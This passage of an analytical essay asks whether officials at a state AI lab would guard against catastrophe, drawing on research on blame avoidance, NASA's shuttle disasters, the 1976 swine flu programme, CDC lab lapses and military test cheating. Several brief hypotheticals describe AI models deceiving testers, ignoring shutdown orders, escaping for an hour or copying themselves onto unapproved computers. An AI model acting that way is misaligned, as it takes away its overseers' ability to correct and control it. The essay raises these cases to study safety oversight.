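The officials who approved launches would be closer to the people in these studies, but the studies mostly measured how people treat risks to their own money or safety, such as lottery tickets, savings and seat belts. In an AI launch, almost all of the danger falls on strangers. In Weißmüller's experiment, participants invested somebody else's money, and the civil servants were still cautious with it. In the disease experiment, where strangers' lives were at stake, public managers were at least as willing to gamble as private ones. Neither experiment involved real losses, so it is hard to say which is the better guide.

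Officials might be more careful with other people's lives if they cared about strangers more than company staff do. Buurman and colleagues tested this with the third option on their list, the donation to charity. New public employees were more likely to donate than new private employees. The difference disappeared after a few years, and public employees who had been in the job longer were less likely to donate. Feeling underpaid reduced a private employee's chance of donating by 5.5 percentage points and a public employee's by 14.6. The researchers think many public employees feel they already give enough by working hard for little pay.

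An €11 donation is weak evidence of how anyone would weigh a catastrophe. But an AI researcher on a government salary could earn a small fraction of what a private lab would pay, and might come to feel that she had already done enough for the public. If she found a problem with a model late on a Friday, she might be less willing to give up her weekend to investigate it.

A dislike of personal risk can also work against safety. Suppose a minister wants to launch a model that has a 4% chance of causing a disaster. The official in charge believes she has a 30% chance of losing her job if she refuses, but that if she approves the launch, she will lose it only if the disaster happens. If she joined the government for the job security, as Pfeifer's findings suggest many people do, she has a strong reason to approve.

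## Would officials guard against embarrassment or against catastrophe?

A state lab would not have enough testers to look for every possible danger, so someone would have to choose which to look for. An official who mainly feared blame would choose those most likely to get her into trouble, and these may not be the ones that could do the most harm.

### Expected blame and expected harm

Expected harm is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the damage it would do, while expected blame is the chance that an official is blamed for it multiplied by how much that would hurt her. The two can differ enormously. People can only blame her for what they can see, and a chatbot that insults a senator makes the news that evening, while a flaw that lets a model deceive its testers might show no sign for years. People also have to connect the harm to her decision, which is hard if dozens of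 colleagues worked on the model and a criminal set off the disaster. If the harm comes after she has left, her successor will face any hearing. Blame also can't hurt her much more once a disaster is bad enough to end her career, however many people die.

Suppose a state lab is about to release a model that might say something offensive and cause a scandal, or might have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a catastrophe.

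| | Chatbot scandal | Hidden dangerous flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 1% |
| Harm to society | 1 | 10,000 |
| Blame for the official | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that it surfaces during her tenure | 100% | 50% |
| Expected harm | 0.2 | 100 |
| Expected blame | 2 | 0.05 |

On average, the flaw does 500 times as much harm as the scandal, but the scandal brings the official 40 times as much blame. Suppose she has one team of testers that could halve the chance of either problem. If they work on the scandal, her expected blame falls by 1 and society's expected harm by 0.1. If they work on the flaw, her expected blame falls by only 0.025, but society's expected harm falls by 50.

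Keeping her in the job longer would not solve this. Even if the flaw were certain to surface during her tenure, her expected blame for it would rise only to 0.1. That would equal her expected blame for the scandal only if a catastrophe hurt her 20 times as much. She would surely fear a catastrophe more, but perhaps not 20 times more if either could end her career.

The example treats her as completely selfish, but a little concern for society would change the result. If she gave each unit of harm to society a fiftieth of the weight she gave to each unit of blame, she would send the testers to look for the flaw. That assumes she believes the 1% figure. An official who privately thought the flaw was far-fetched would still assign the testers to the scandal.

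### What voters reward

The politicians above her may have even less reason to prevent disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters with US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared changes in each county's vote with changes in its spending, so that the county's usual politics would not distort the result.

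Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. But between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with about $3 billion on relief. They calculated that spending another $1 per person before the 2000 election would have cost $291 million and left the country about $4 billion better off. The true gain would probably be smaller, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

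Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave the researchers one reason for the emphasis on relief. After the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics focused on the government's failures to help the victims afterwards. The agency took the blame for its slow response, so it put more effort into responding.

Timing does not seem to explain why voters ignored preparedness. They gave no credit even for projects that a president started and finished in one term, and spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. They also ignored large projects as much as small ones. Most clearly, voters rewarded payments to individuals but not relief that helped everybody, such as clearing debris. The researchers had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters ignored preparedness because journalists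 did.

A safer AI model also helps everybody a little and nobody in particular, so a president could expect few votes for it. Voters who don't reward prevention might still punish disasters, but Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party lost few or no votes because of disaster damage, though it may have lost more when the disaster came close to the election. Hurricane Katrina was probably an exception. The Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008 even though the government had spent more than $94 billion on relief, and most of the coverage was about the botched response in the first days.

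Voters may also want more preparedness than they vote for. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a national survey experiment in which the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. This is compatible with how people vote, because a survey asks them about preparedness directly, whereas in an election they have to remember a levee that held. Politicians who wanted to spend more on AI safety might therefore find the public willing, as long as somebody kept raising the subject.

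### Avoiding complaints

Most officials at a state lab would never face an election, but they would hear complaints. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2007) studied how complaints influence the state commissions that regulate US electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, its commission can open a formal review and make the utility charge less.

The utility knows its own costs better than anyone else. If the commissioners open a review that turns out to be unjustified, the utility can embarrass them in the press, and the figures will come out at the hearing anyway. If they fail to act when they should, the utility keeps quiet and its customers rarely find out about the mistake.

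In Leaver's model, commissioners want to do a good job, but they also want to impress their peers and future employers. Suppose that skilled commissioners judge a utility's costs correctly 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, and that half of all commissioners are skilled. An employer who can't tell them apart expects a mistake 25% of the time. A skilled commissioner benefits when people examine her reviews, because she makes mistakes only 10% of the time. A weak one makes them 40% of the time, so she has a reason to avoid reviews and leave prices alone. If weak commissioners never opened reviews, employers would assume that anyone who did was skilled, so weak ones open them occasionally. The result is fewer reviews than the public should want, even though no commissioner is corrupt.

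The length of a commissioner's term matters because she enjoys having made a good decision for as long as she stays in the job, but carries her reputation with her afterwards. Leaver captures this in a formula for how heavily reputation weighs against doing the job well:

weight on reputation = 1 ÷ ((1 + i)^(T+1) − 1)

Here i is the rate at which the commissioner discounts the future and T is the number of years she serves. If i is 5%, the weight on reputation is about 3.6 for a four-year term and 1.8 for an eight-year term. Longer terms should therefore lead to more reviews when costs are falling. People who worry about corruption would predict the opposite, since a utility has more time to buy the favour of a commissioner who stays longer.

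Leaver tested the two predictions on 99 electricity companies in 39 states between 1982 and 1990. The results fitted her model and contradicted the corruption theory. Moving from a five-year term to a six-year one raised the chance of a review by about 12 percentage points for the companies whose costs had fallen most, and made no difference for those whose costs had risen most. Each extra year of the term was also associated with the average household saving about $20 a year.

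Five of the states changed the length of their terms during the period, including Pennsylvania, which cut its terms from ten years to five in 1986. In those five states the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In states that kept terms of six years or more, it fell only from 57% to 24%. The difference is only weakly significant, and the records do not reliably show whether the commission or the company had asked for each review. Only household bills were at stake, so the study can't show how officials would behave if they thought a mistake could kill people.

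At a state lab, a safety reviewer could face the same pressure as a weak commissioner. If she held back a model that turned out to be harmless, the team that built it could complain to the minister, and businesses waiting for it to the newspapers. If she approved a dangerous one, the only people who knew might be the engineers who wanted it released. An unsure reviewer would then have a reason to approve, even if she wanted to keep the public safe.

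Officials face the opposite pressure, towards caution, when the victims of a false approval can complain and those of a false delay cannot, as critics of the Food and Drug Administration think happens with drugs. Whether officials lean towards caution therefore depends partly on which mistakes an organised group is ready to point out. Consumer and safety groups could help if a government gave them enough access to a lab to notice bad approvals. Leaver suggests longer terms and fewer mid-career appointments of people who have their next job in mind. Naval Reactors already gives its director an eight-year term, but many AI engineers would expect to return to a private company within two or three years.

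### Choices that are safe only for the official

In these cases the official protects herself by doing nothing. She may also protect herself by doing something more dangerous than the alternative, as investors did when they followed the crowd into overpriced assets before 2008. Some of the defensive medicine that Artinger and colleagues mention works the same way. A doctor who orders unnecessary surgery to avoid a lawsuit exposes the patient to the risks of an operation.

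Suppose an official at a state lab can choose between two safeguards for a new model. Every other lab uses the first, which has a 5% chance of failing badly. Her own engineers designed the second, which has a 2% chance. If the first fails, she can say that she followed standard practice, and she receives 2 units of blame. If the second fails, people will ask why she experimented with public safety, and she receives 10. Her expected blame is 0.1 with the standard safeguard and 0.2 with the better one, so to minimize blame she chooses the standard safeguard, even though it is two and a half times as likely to fail.

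When every lab reasons this way, they may all rely on the same safeguard, and someone who learns to defeat it can defeat it at all of them. The investors of 2008 created a similar danger for the economy, because their losses all came at once.

Economists have shown that career concerns can also lead people to stand out on purpose. Leaver mentions work by Levy in which decision-makers reject good advice to look clever. The director of a state lab might similarly overrule her safety team to prove she was not a timid bureaucrat. A government could do little about this motive, but it could reduce the pressure to follow standard practice by having a panel judge the evidence for an unusual safeguard before the lab used it. If the safeguard then failed, the record would show that the director had good reasons for choosing it.

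### How NASA exchanged one mistake for another

An organisation's structure can also favour one kind of mistake over another. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, built a theory of how an agency's structure affects both false approvals and false delays, and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. An agency can arrange its reviewers in a chain, so that all must approve, or side by side, so that one approval is enough. If each reviewer independently makes the wrong call 10% of the time, a chain produces far fewer false approvals than the side-by-side arrangement, but far more false delays.

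| Arrangement | Dangerous launches approved | Safe launches held back |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 19% | 1% |
| Three reviewers, the majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% |

An agency with two reviewers can reduce needless delays only by approving more unsafe actions, and vice versa. Paying for a third reviewer lets it reduce both mistakes, but when money is short, managers have to decide which one worries them more, and politics influences that decision. In Heimann's account, NASA's changes in the years before Challenger reduced needless delays but made it easier for an unsafe launch to go ahead.

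Heimann developed the argument in a later book, *Acceptable Risks*, which compares NASA's crewed flights with the Food and Drug Administration's handling of new medicines, especially for AIDS. Politicians tell both agencies to prevent major accidents and not to obstruct useful technology. Just after a disaster, preventing accidents matters more. After some quiet years, delays and costs are much easier to see than the accidents that careful reviewers have prevented, so avoiding obstruction becomes more important again.

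A long run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each launch has a 4% chance of disaster, twenty in a row still have a 44% chance of going well. After such a run, the reviewers who kept asking for more tests might seem a needless expense, and a manager who cut their number would probably get through her first few launches without a disaster.

*Success, Failure, and NASA Culture* (Johnson, 2013), an article in NASA's own magazine, describes swings between cost-cutting and safety before and after Challenger. Many of NASA's safety procedures exist because rockets and satellites kept failing in the 1950s and 1960s. *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann, 2005) describes "cycles of failure" that can trap organisations in charge of dangerous technology. NASA has had few disasters, so it is hard to prove that politics caused the swings, but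 they are what one would expect if officials worried most about whichever mistake people had complained about last.

A state lab might not be steadily cautious, because its caution might depend on how recently something had gone wrong. A new lab would have no disaster of its own to remember. NASA could recover from each of its accidents and tighten its procedures, but a lab that lost control of a very powerful model might not have that chance.

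### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

Officials sometimes act against a catastrophe before there are clear signs of it. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu appeared at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One man died, thirteen fell ill and up to 500 recruits had probably caught the virus. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 450,000 Americans, and most people under fifty had no immunity to it. But investigators could not find it spreading anywhere else.

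Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, used files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Staff at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, expected trouble whatever they did, and one of them called it "a no-win situation". If a pandemic came, people who couldn't get a vaccine would be furious, and others would catch something else and think the vaccine had failed. If it didn't come, the agency would be accused of crying wolf.

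On 10 March the CDC's outside experts met to advise on a vaccine. They all thought a pandemic was possible, and most put the chance between 2% and 20%, but none told the others their figure. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, raised the possibility of making the vaccine and storing it until there was evidence that the disease was spreading. The agency's staff had already rejected this because a vaccine takes two weeks to work, and air travellers could carry the flu across the country in less time.

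Another official had given the CDC's director, David Sencer, a different reason. If people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, the public would conclude that the government had done nothing. Sencer wrote a memo recommending that the government vaccinate all 213 million Americans in three months, and pointed out that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Neustadt and Fineberg think the memo reads as if he designed it so that politicians could not refuse, since a refusal might leak. His colleagues believed he was only making the strongest case he could.

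President Ford announced the programme later that month, and vaccinations began in October. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. In December the government stopped the programme because of evidence that the vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The pandemic never came, and people in and around Washington remembered the programme as a fiasco. Sencer lost his job.

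Fear of blame alone does not explain why Sencer recommended it. If the chance of a pandemic was 10%, someone who only wanted to minimise blame would have stored the vaccine unless she expected at least nine times as much blame for being unprepared for a pandemic as for a false alarm. The ratio would be four at a 20% chance and 49 at a 2% chance. Since Sencer lost his job over the false alarm, it is hard to see how the punishment for being unprepared could have been nine times worse. Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that the staff's commitment to preventing disease outweighed their worries about the agency. That is good evidence against the selfish official in the earlier example, and a reason to hire people for a state lab who already take catastrophe seriously.

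Their treatment afterwards is less encouraging, because much of official Washington judged the programme by its result. If officials act whenever there is a 10% chance of a pandemic, no pandemic will follow nine times out of ten, even if every decision was sensible. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise the officials for committing themselves too early to more than they had to decide, and for not settling what evidence would change their minds, but not for taking the threat seriously.

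If a state lab stopped a launch, nobody would know whether it had prevented a catastrophe. Suppose an official refused twenty launches that each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. On average, one refusal would have prevented a catastrophe and the other nineteen would have been unnecessary, but all twenty would look like false alarms.

The next officials in charge were still willing to act after this experience. In early 1977 a different kind of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it also contained the swine flu vaccine. Joseph Califano, who had been health secretary for less than two weeks, had to decide whether to release it. He followed his experts' advice and released it to protect the old and the sick.

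### Whether people now fear an AI catastrophe enough

The expected-blame example assumes that nobody is looking for the hidden flaw. Supporters of a state lab can reply that, with AI, people now are. Newspapers and politicians discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and an official who ignored the risk could not claim afterwards that nobody had warned her. American officials have also acted before a disaster, when they restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 on security grounds in June 2026.

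The swine flu affair supports this reply, because memories of 1918 made it risky for officials to do nothing. So does airport security, since Healy and Malhotra point out that the US government invested heavily, perhaps too heavily, in protecting passenger jets after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the danger was so vivid. Voters can respond in the same way. In 2006, a year after Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood defences, with 64% in favour. Most of the money was for the Central Valley, but even voters in Los Angeles, who would get little direct benefit, supported the bonds. Experts had warned about the valley's levees well before Katrina, with little effect.

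Public concern can also fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but that difference can't explain so large a drop. Hurricane Betsy in 1965 had led the federal government to start improving the city's levees. The government moved the completion date from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived.

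A vivid danger can also draw attention away from others. If the public pictures an AI catastrophe as a model helping terrorists make a virus, officials will have good reason to test for that. They will have less reason to test for a kind of failure that no journalist has described, even if their own engineers think it is more likely.

In the late 1990s FEMA tried to make prevention more visible by giving 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million. Under the programme, called Project Impact, local leaders and businesses worked together to prepare for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this evidence only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake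 near Seattle. Project Impact got some of the credit for limiting the damage.

A government could also make officials answer for dangerous flaws before they cause harm. Suppose the 1% chance of a catastrophe in the earlier example comes from a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw and a 5% chance that a flawed model causes a catastrophe. If outside inspectors would find and publish half of such flaws, and the official's blame for a published flaw was 10, her expected blame would rise from 0.05 to about 1. That is still less than the 2 she expects from a chatbot scandal, but it is enough to make her want some of her testers to look for the flaw before the inspectors do.

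This works only while people care about what the inspectors find. In New Orleans, public concern about the levees fell to a fifteenth of its earlier level. If concern about AI fell as far, and her blame for a published flaw fell in proportion, her expected blame from the inspections would be about 0.07. She would then have little more reason to look for the flaw than she had without inspectors.

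## When government agencies hid or missed safety problems

The earlier examples assume that officials work out how much blame to expect and act accordingly, but real officials may not think this way. Inquiries into accidents and scandals at US agencies recorded who knew about a danger, whom they told and why the information went no further. Some people kept quiet out of fear, but fear of blame explains less than one might expect in the best-known case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

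### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints of its booster rockets, and in the cold that morning one joint leaked burning gas. A private contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters, and managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Those managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and he reported to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters.

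The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, reconstructed the night before the launch. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time, and engineers at Thiokol, the booster contractor, feared that cold rubber O-rings would seal the joints too slowly. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that a new temperature limit the night before a launch might delay the flight until April.

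Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, Stanley Reinartz, a Marshall manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

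Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a flight was safe. That night he felt he had to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't.

Reinartz admitted deciding not to take the dispute to Aldrich. Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but he did not mention the O-rings. He testified that the O-rings were a matter for his own level of management, which had settled it. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all said they had not known that Thiokol had objected. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

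One person did cite the risk of blame that night as a reason for caution. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the launch. Supporters of a state AI lab hope officials will think this way. But McDonald had no power to stop the launch, and the managers told him it was not his concern.

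The commission also found that the warnings had failed to reach senior managers for years. After serious O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, Marshall had imposed a "launch constraint", a formal finding that the problem was serious enough to stop a launch. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew it existed. In 1983 NASA had also shortened the list of problems that project managers had to report to the shuttle programme's managers. A director of safety had requested the change to streamline the system.

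Few people outside the project were in a position to notice. Marshall's safety office reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware it was meant to check. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on shuttle safety, and another spent a tenth. Engineers found damage to the type of joint that later failed on Challenger on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, then on more than half of the flights after that, but nobody put the figures together. The commission thought Moore had been misled unintentionally.

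### Whether anyone at NASA broke the rules

The commission concluded that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to please a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first took a similar view. She was looking for a case of an organisation breaking its own rules, and the commission's report made her think she had found one, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

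Vaughan first thought the Challenger disaster was caused by misconduct, but records in the National Archives changed her mind. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she argues that it was a mistake. Engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings after many flights. Each time, they ran tests, found a cause that seemed particular to that flight, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next time, they judged the damage by a standard that already allowed for some. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". The staff also followed every procedure, which reassured them that their conclusions were right.

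She uses "structural secrecy" to describe how dividing work between departments and sites hides information even when nobody means to hide it. The teleconference linked three sites by telephone only. People at the two NASA sites didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at the other sites expected the launch to be called off. Some participants had useful information but thought it was not their place to speak. All but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the O-rings but not a catastrophe.

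The commission says that Marshall was required to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers and did not, while Vaughan says that the actions it called violations were consistent with NASA's procedures. Both could be partly right, because after the cuts of 1983 it was unclear what managers had to report. The philosopher Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, attacks Vaughan for presenting the launch as business as usual by administrators who were only following bureaucratic habits. His warning is fair, since Reinartz could choose whether to call Aldrich. But Vaughan does think that people should answer for the harm they cause. She objects to an agency only punishing them, because their successors will face the same pressures.

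Gradual acceptance of risk is a danger for a state AI lab even if its staff are honest and unafraid. Suppose a model ignores an order to shut down in one test out of a thousand. Engineers trace this to an odd prompt, fix the problem and release the model. The rate rises to three in a thousand for the next model and ten in a thousand for the one after that, and the team finds an explanation each time. The team now accepts a failure rate that would have stopped the first release.

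A written limit can interrupt this process. NASA called off Challenger's launch the day before the disaster because of high crosswinds. There was a limit for wind but none for the temperature of the joints, and the launch director testified that he would have obeyed a temperature limit. But even a formal limit does little if the manager responsible for the hardware can waive it alone, as Mulloy did.

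### Columbia

NASA made many changes to improve safety after Challenger. Seventeen years later, in January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth about two weeks later, killing its crew of seven.

This time the people in charge knew about the danger while the shuttle was still in orbit. Engineers and managers asked three times for images of the wing. The first request went to Wayne Hale, a manager who held a top-secret clearance and knew how to ask the military for such pictures. Investigators counted at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to an excerpt of their findings published by Spaceflight Now.

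Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, reports that the mission manager turned down some requests for pictures because they had not gone through the proper channels, because taking the pictures would delay the next launch, and because she thought nobody could do anything about the damage anyway. A manager who believes nothing can be done can get only bad news from a picture. At a state lab, a director who thought that nobody could recall a model whose weights had leaked might likewise see no point in finding out what it could do.

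However, there is little evidence that the managers avoided the pictures out of fear. Foam had hit shuttles many times and done minor damage, so the managers thought of it as a maintenance problem. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) recalls researching the accident with Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer. They argued that leaders tend to play down ambiguous threats, and that NASA's culture made it hard for technical experts to disagree or share bad news.

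In its first briefings to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA described a "risk-averse philosophy" under which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of its 2003 report, the board wrote that this description did not reflect reality. Safety staff often accepted critical risks without good evidence, even when they had the tools to get it.

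Few agencies have failed as visibly as NASA did in 1986, on live television and then under investigation by a presidential commission. Its managers still came to treat a new warning sign as routine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that visible failure makes an agency careful.

The board concluded that management practices had caused the accident as much as the foam had. This resembles Vaughan's explanation of Challenger but is not independent support for it, because according to an essay in a NASA history volume, the board gave organisational causes equal weight partly at her urging. The board also predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes it recommended.

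### Starliner

In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule developed propulsion faults in orbit during a crewed test that was supposed to last 8 to 14 days. NASA kept the capsule at the space station while it reviewed the data and ran tests on the ground, then sent it home empty in September. The two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, came back in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

NASA began investigating the Starliner flight in February 2025 and published its 311-page report a year later. The agency classified the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious class of accident, which also includes Challenger and Columbia (*NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, Astronomy, 2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote to staff that "the most troubling failure revealed by this investigation is not hardware" (*NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*).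 He blamed decision-making and leadership. Roberto thinks many of the problems he and his colleagues found after Columbia also led to the problems on Starliner.

NASA has also shown signs of improvement. In 2024, when it was unsure whether Boeing's capsule was safe, it chose the safer way to bring the astronauts home, although this embarrassed Boeing and kept the crew in space for months. In 1986, its managers had treated similar uncertainty as a reason to launch. The choice was easier in 2024 because another company's capsule was available.

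Publishing such a critical report is also a change from the silence before Challenger, but it probably did little harm to NASA's new leaders. Isaacman was not in charge during the flight, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* points out that the investigation began just after a new administration took office. Officials who admit their predecessors' mistakes get credit for honesty and none of the blame. Agencies may therefore be most open about a failure just after a change of government, which could be too late for a state lab whose model was already causing harm.

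### Anthrax and flu at the CDC

Fear of blame is much easier to see in two accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014. In one, scientists treated anthrax, which forms spores, with a method meant to kill bacteria that don't. They then sent samples to other laboratories without confirming that the anthrax was dead, according to *CDC anthrax, avian flu lapses point to broader problems in lab safety*. In the other, a CDC flu laboratory sent the Department of Agriculture a sample contaminated with a deadly strain of bird flu. No one fell ill in either accident.

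The CDC's director, Tom Frieden, heard about the anthrax exposure the day it came to light, but he didn't learn of the flu mistake for about six weeks. At a press briefing, which ISHN published as *CDC chief on recent lab incidents*, a reporter asked whether staff were afraid to tell their managers. Frieden called the delay "very unusual behavior for CDC".

Outside advisers who reviewed the laboratories were less sure that it was unusual. They wrote in a report published by the CDC that a "significant percentage" of staff feared negative repercussions from reporting accidents. Some feared for themselves and others for the agency. Joseph Kanabrocki, a panel member, told Scientific American (*Why the CDC Was Blasted over Lab Safety Violations*) that staff had said they didn't want to get the agency in trouble.

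Security rules made this worse. The bird flu strain was a "select agent", a pathogen that the US government controls strictly because terrorists might use it. According to KHOU's *Safety experts slam lax safety practices at CDC labs*, the advisers found that staff worried more about having broken the security rules than about the failure to contain the virus. Rules meant to prevent theft had given staff a reason not to report an accident. An engineer at a state AI lab could face the same problem if she found that a model had copied itself onto an unapproved computer, because reporting it would mean admitting to what might look like a security breach.

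Loyalty to the agency can lead employees to hide honest mistakes even when the agency has a policy of not punishing them. In the earlier example, an engineer whose agent escaped for an hour would report it if she faced only a reprimand, a harm of 5, and thought the chance of discovery was above 5%. Suppose she also minds the lab's embarrassment, which would be a harm of 40 to her however the news came out. The total harm to her would be 45 if she reported the escape and 140 if a cover-up were discovered, so she would report only if she thought the chance of discovery was above 32%. Her managers would have to convince her both that she is safe and that reporting helps the lab.

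Frieden appointed a director of laboratory safety who reported directly to him. He also ordered discipline for anyone who had knowingly broken protocols or failed to report an accident properly. Punishing concealment makes sense if the agency also promises to protect people who come forward, but frightened staff might remember only the punishment.

The evidence from the CDC is limited because the survey asked staff about their worries, not whether they had concealed accidents, and the advisers' description of its results is vague. The advisers also found that safety training was fragmented and mostly online. The anthrax mistake itself came from using the wrong method and had nothing to do with blame.

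### False reports in the US Army

People also misreport when telling the truth would be impractical. For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), a US Army War College study, Wong and Gerras held discussion groups with officers across the Army. They found that commanders passed down more requirements than units could meet, and that officers had to certify that their units had met them, so officers certified things that weren't true. Wong and Gerras also mention officers who fudged a trusted sergeant's weight on an evaluation or wrote off a container of surplus sunglasses.

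When a safety team is required to do more work than it has time for, any report that it finished everything is false. Suppose each safety team at a state AI lab has 200 working days a year and headquarters requires 230 days' worth of tests. Even a team that does nothing else can complete only 87% of the required work. If every team reports 100%, at least 13% of the reported work never took place, and nobody at headquarters can tell whether the teams skipped the least useful tests or the hardest ones.

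Fear of blame only partly explains the false reports. An officer who admitted that her unit had fallen short might look worse than colleagues who lied, so she had a defensive reason to lie too. But Wong and Gerras argue that the Army encouraged and approved much of the dishonesty, so her superiors often didn't want to hear the truth. Unlike the managers above Mulloy, they had a good idea that the reports were false.

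The study is based on conversations, so it can't show how often officers lie or how much harm the lying does. Most of its examples concern paperwork. Wong and Gerras suspect that the problem exists in most large bureaucracies, which would include large companies. A government would be especially likely to have this problem if it responded to every worry about its AI lab with another mandatory report.

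### Cheating among nuclear missile officers

In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests, mostly by sending each other the answers by phone. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* lists the Air Force investigators' findings.

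| What the officers did | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Sent answers only | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Received information about the test | 30 |
| Asked for information but didn't get it | 3 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Total | 79 |

Investigators might never have found the cheating without an unrelated drug inquiry that led them to two officers at the base, according to Newstalk KGVO's *nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The Navy, by contrast, learned of the cheating on its reactor exams from a sailor who reported it.

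Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear missile force, said that its leaders' focus on perfection had led commanders to micromanage their staff and enforce a "zero-defect standard", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*. Even very good officers were unlikely to meet that standard for long. Someone who answers each question correctly 98% of the time has a 55% chance of a perfect score on a 30-question test, and a less than 3% chance of six perfect scores in a row. An officer who saw colleagues get perfect scores every month would have good reason to suspect that they were cheating, and to worry about how her own honest score looked.

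This is the clearest example of fear of blame producing false information about safety. The tests were meant to show which officers did not know the procedures for handling nuclear weapons, but the demand for perfection defeated that purpose. Fear was probably not the only cause. According to the Observer-Reporter, investigators found evidence that, before trainees reached a missile base, instructors had led them to expect help on tests. New officers may have cheated because it seemed normal, just as NASA engineers learned to expect damaged O-rings.

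The Air Force removed nine midlevel commanders at Malmstrom and let the colonel in charge resign and retire. The investigators also criticised leaders much further up, but nobody outside the base's missile wing was punished. The Air Force also asked a group of 69, including maintenance crews, security staff and Navy submariners, to recommend changes to the missile force. The defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, ordered wider reviews of the country's nuclear forces (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015).

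### What the inquiries leave out

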